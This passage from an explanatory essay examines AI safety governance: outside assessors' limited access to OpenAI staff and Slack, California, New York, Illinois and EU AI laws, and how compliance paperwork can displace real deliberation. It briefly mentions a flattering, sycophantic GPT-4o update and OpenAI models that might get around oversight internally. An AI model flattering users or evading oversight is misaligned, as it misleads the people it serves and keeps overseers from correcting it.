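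The arrangements still fall short of the employee-like access Sam Altman promised in September. Transluce says it does not have this. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, points out that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two seem able to talk to employees. If an employee approaches Apollo without being approved by OpenAI in advance, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

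The restriction on Slack makes it harder to find out whether a company listens to its staff. According to the *New York Times*, the team that doubted the flattering GPT-4o update had discussed sycophancy in a Slack channel. Under today's terms, an assessor could test the model and study the scores but could not read that channel. An employee with a vague worry is also unlikely to raise it with an outsider if the company must join the conversation.

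None of these published terms lets an assessor stop a launch. Assessors can still have considerable influence through what they publish and whom they alarm. NPR mentions a METR report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, after which some people called for new regulation. But all five assignments concern dangerous behaviour and the controls on it. Nobody has hired Transluce to study whether a chatbot should encourage lonely people to come back every day, and it would be a poor choice for that job, which requires interviewing lonely people.

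### What the laws require

A government can set rules that a company cannot waive when a rival launches a product. Most of the new laws, though, require companies to document or report something.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls it the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

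The EU's broader AI Act covers "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring. For these uses, companies must manage risks throughout a system's life, keep technical records and provide for human oversight. An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

| Law | Main demands | Starts | Does it require deliberation? |
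|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | A published safety framework; incident reports within 15 days; protection for whistleblowers | January 2026 | No |
| New York RAISE Act | A published safety framework; incident reports within 72 hours | January 2027 | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Duties like those of the other two states; yearly independent audits | January 2027; audits from 2028 | No, but auditors may ask how the company decided |
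| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Risk management, technical records, human oversight | December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system | Partly, since companies must consider harm to people's rights |

The state laws address catastrophes and apply to companies that build the most advanced models. SB 53 sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The law protects employees who report such a danger, but it does not cover an employee's objection that a feed is making a town's politics nastier.

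The European rules come closer to requiring deliberation. They would cover the insurance company that turned addresses into risk scores, because pricing life and health insurance for individuals is on the high-risk list. Before using the system, the insurer would have to assess which groups it could affect and how it might harm their rights. The written assessment would provide a place to combine the engineer's knowledge of census blocks with the lawyer's knowledge of discrimination, although the insurer could still complete it without any discussion among its staff.

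### Resources and paperwork

Law will probably bring resources to responsible AI work, since legal risk motivated product teams more than anything else in Ahlawat and colleagues' interviews. But those interviews and the review of 161 studies also described compliance work that crowded out other aims or that staff lacked the means to do well.

Both accounts can be true of the same company. Suppose an ethics team of ten spends all its time with product teams. Because of a new law, the company hires five more people for the team, but the required paperwork occupies eight. The team now has fifteen people, but only seven still work with product teams. Companies fund work that regulators can check, and it is far easier to check whether a document exists than whether a discussion was honest.

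OpenAI's response to the laws fits this pattern, although it is only one case. In May 2026 it published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices meet California's law and the EU's code for general-purpose AI. OpenAI (2026) says that the Preparedness Framework remains the basis of its approach and includes practices that go beyond what the law requires. So the laws led OpenAI to describe its safety work in public, where critics can check whether the company does what it says, but they may have changed little about the work itself.

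OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework mostly covers models the company has released, and some internal uses where a model might get around oversight. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the company will formally review the framework at least once a year. That schedule is slow for a company that had to revise its rules for training twice between July and October.

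It is too early to judge the laws by their effects. SB 53 is less than a year old, the other two state laws have not taken effect, and the interviews about the power of legal risk predate all three. The Illinois audits could provide better evidence from 2028 if auditors do more than compare a company's conduct with its published framework, because a company that promised little could easily pass that comparison.

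An auditor could also check directly for deliberation if companies had to record objections to each launch and how they answered them. The auditor could then read the records for a random sample of launches. Say the feed team launched 120 changes in a quarter, 6 of them over an objection that nobody answered. A random sample of 20 changes would include at least one of those six about two times in three. These audits would not make the team's answers wise, and engineers might stop writing their objections down. But a manager who knew that an auditor might read the record would have some reason to answer an objection properly before launching.

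None of the state laws would require such a record for a change to a feed, because adjusting the weight given to comments would not risk anything close to 50 deaths. In Europe, the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess each year how their recommendation systems affect public debate and people's rights, and again before they introduce anything likely to have a critical impact. One small change to a ranking weight would hardly qualify, so the 96 changes that together raised views of abusive comments by 10% might never trigger an extra assessment, because the platform would have launched them one at a time.
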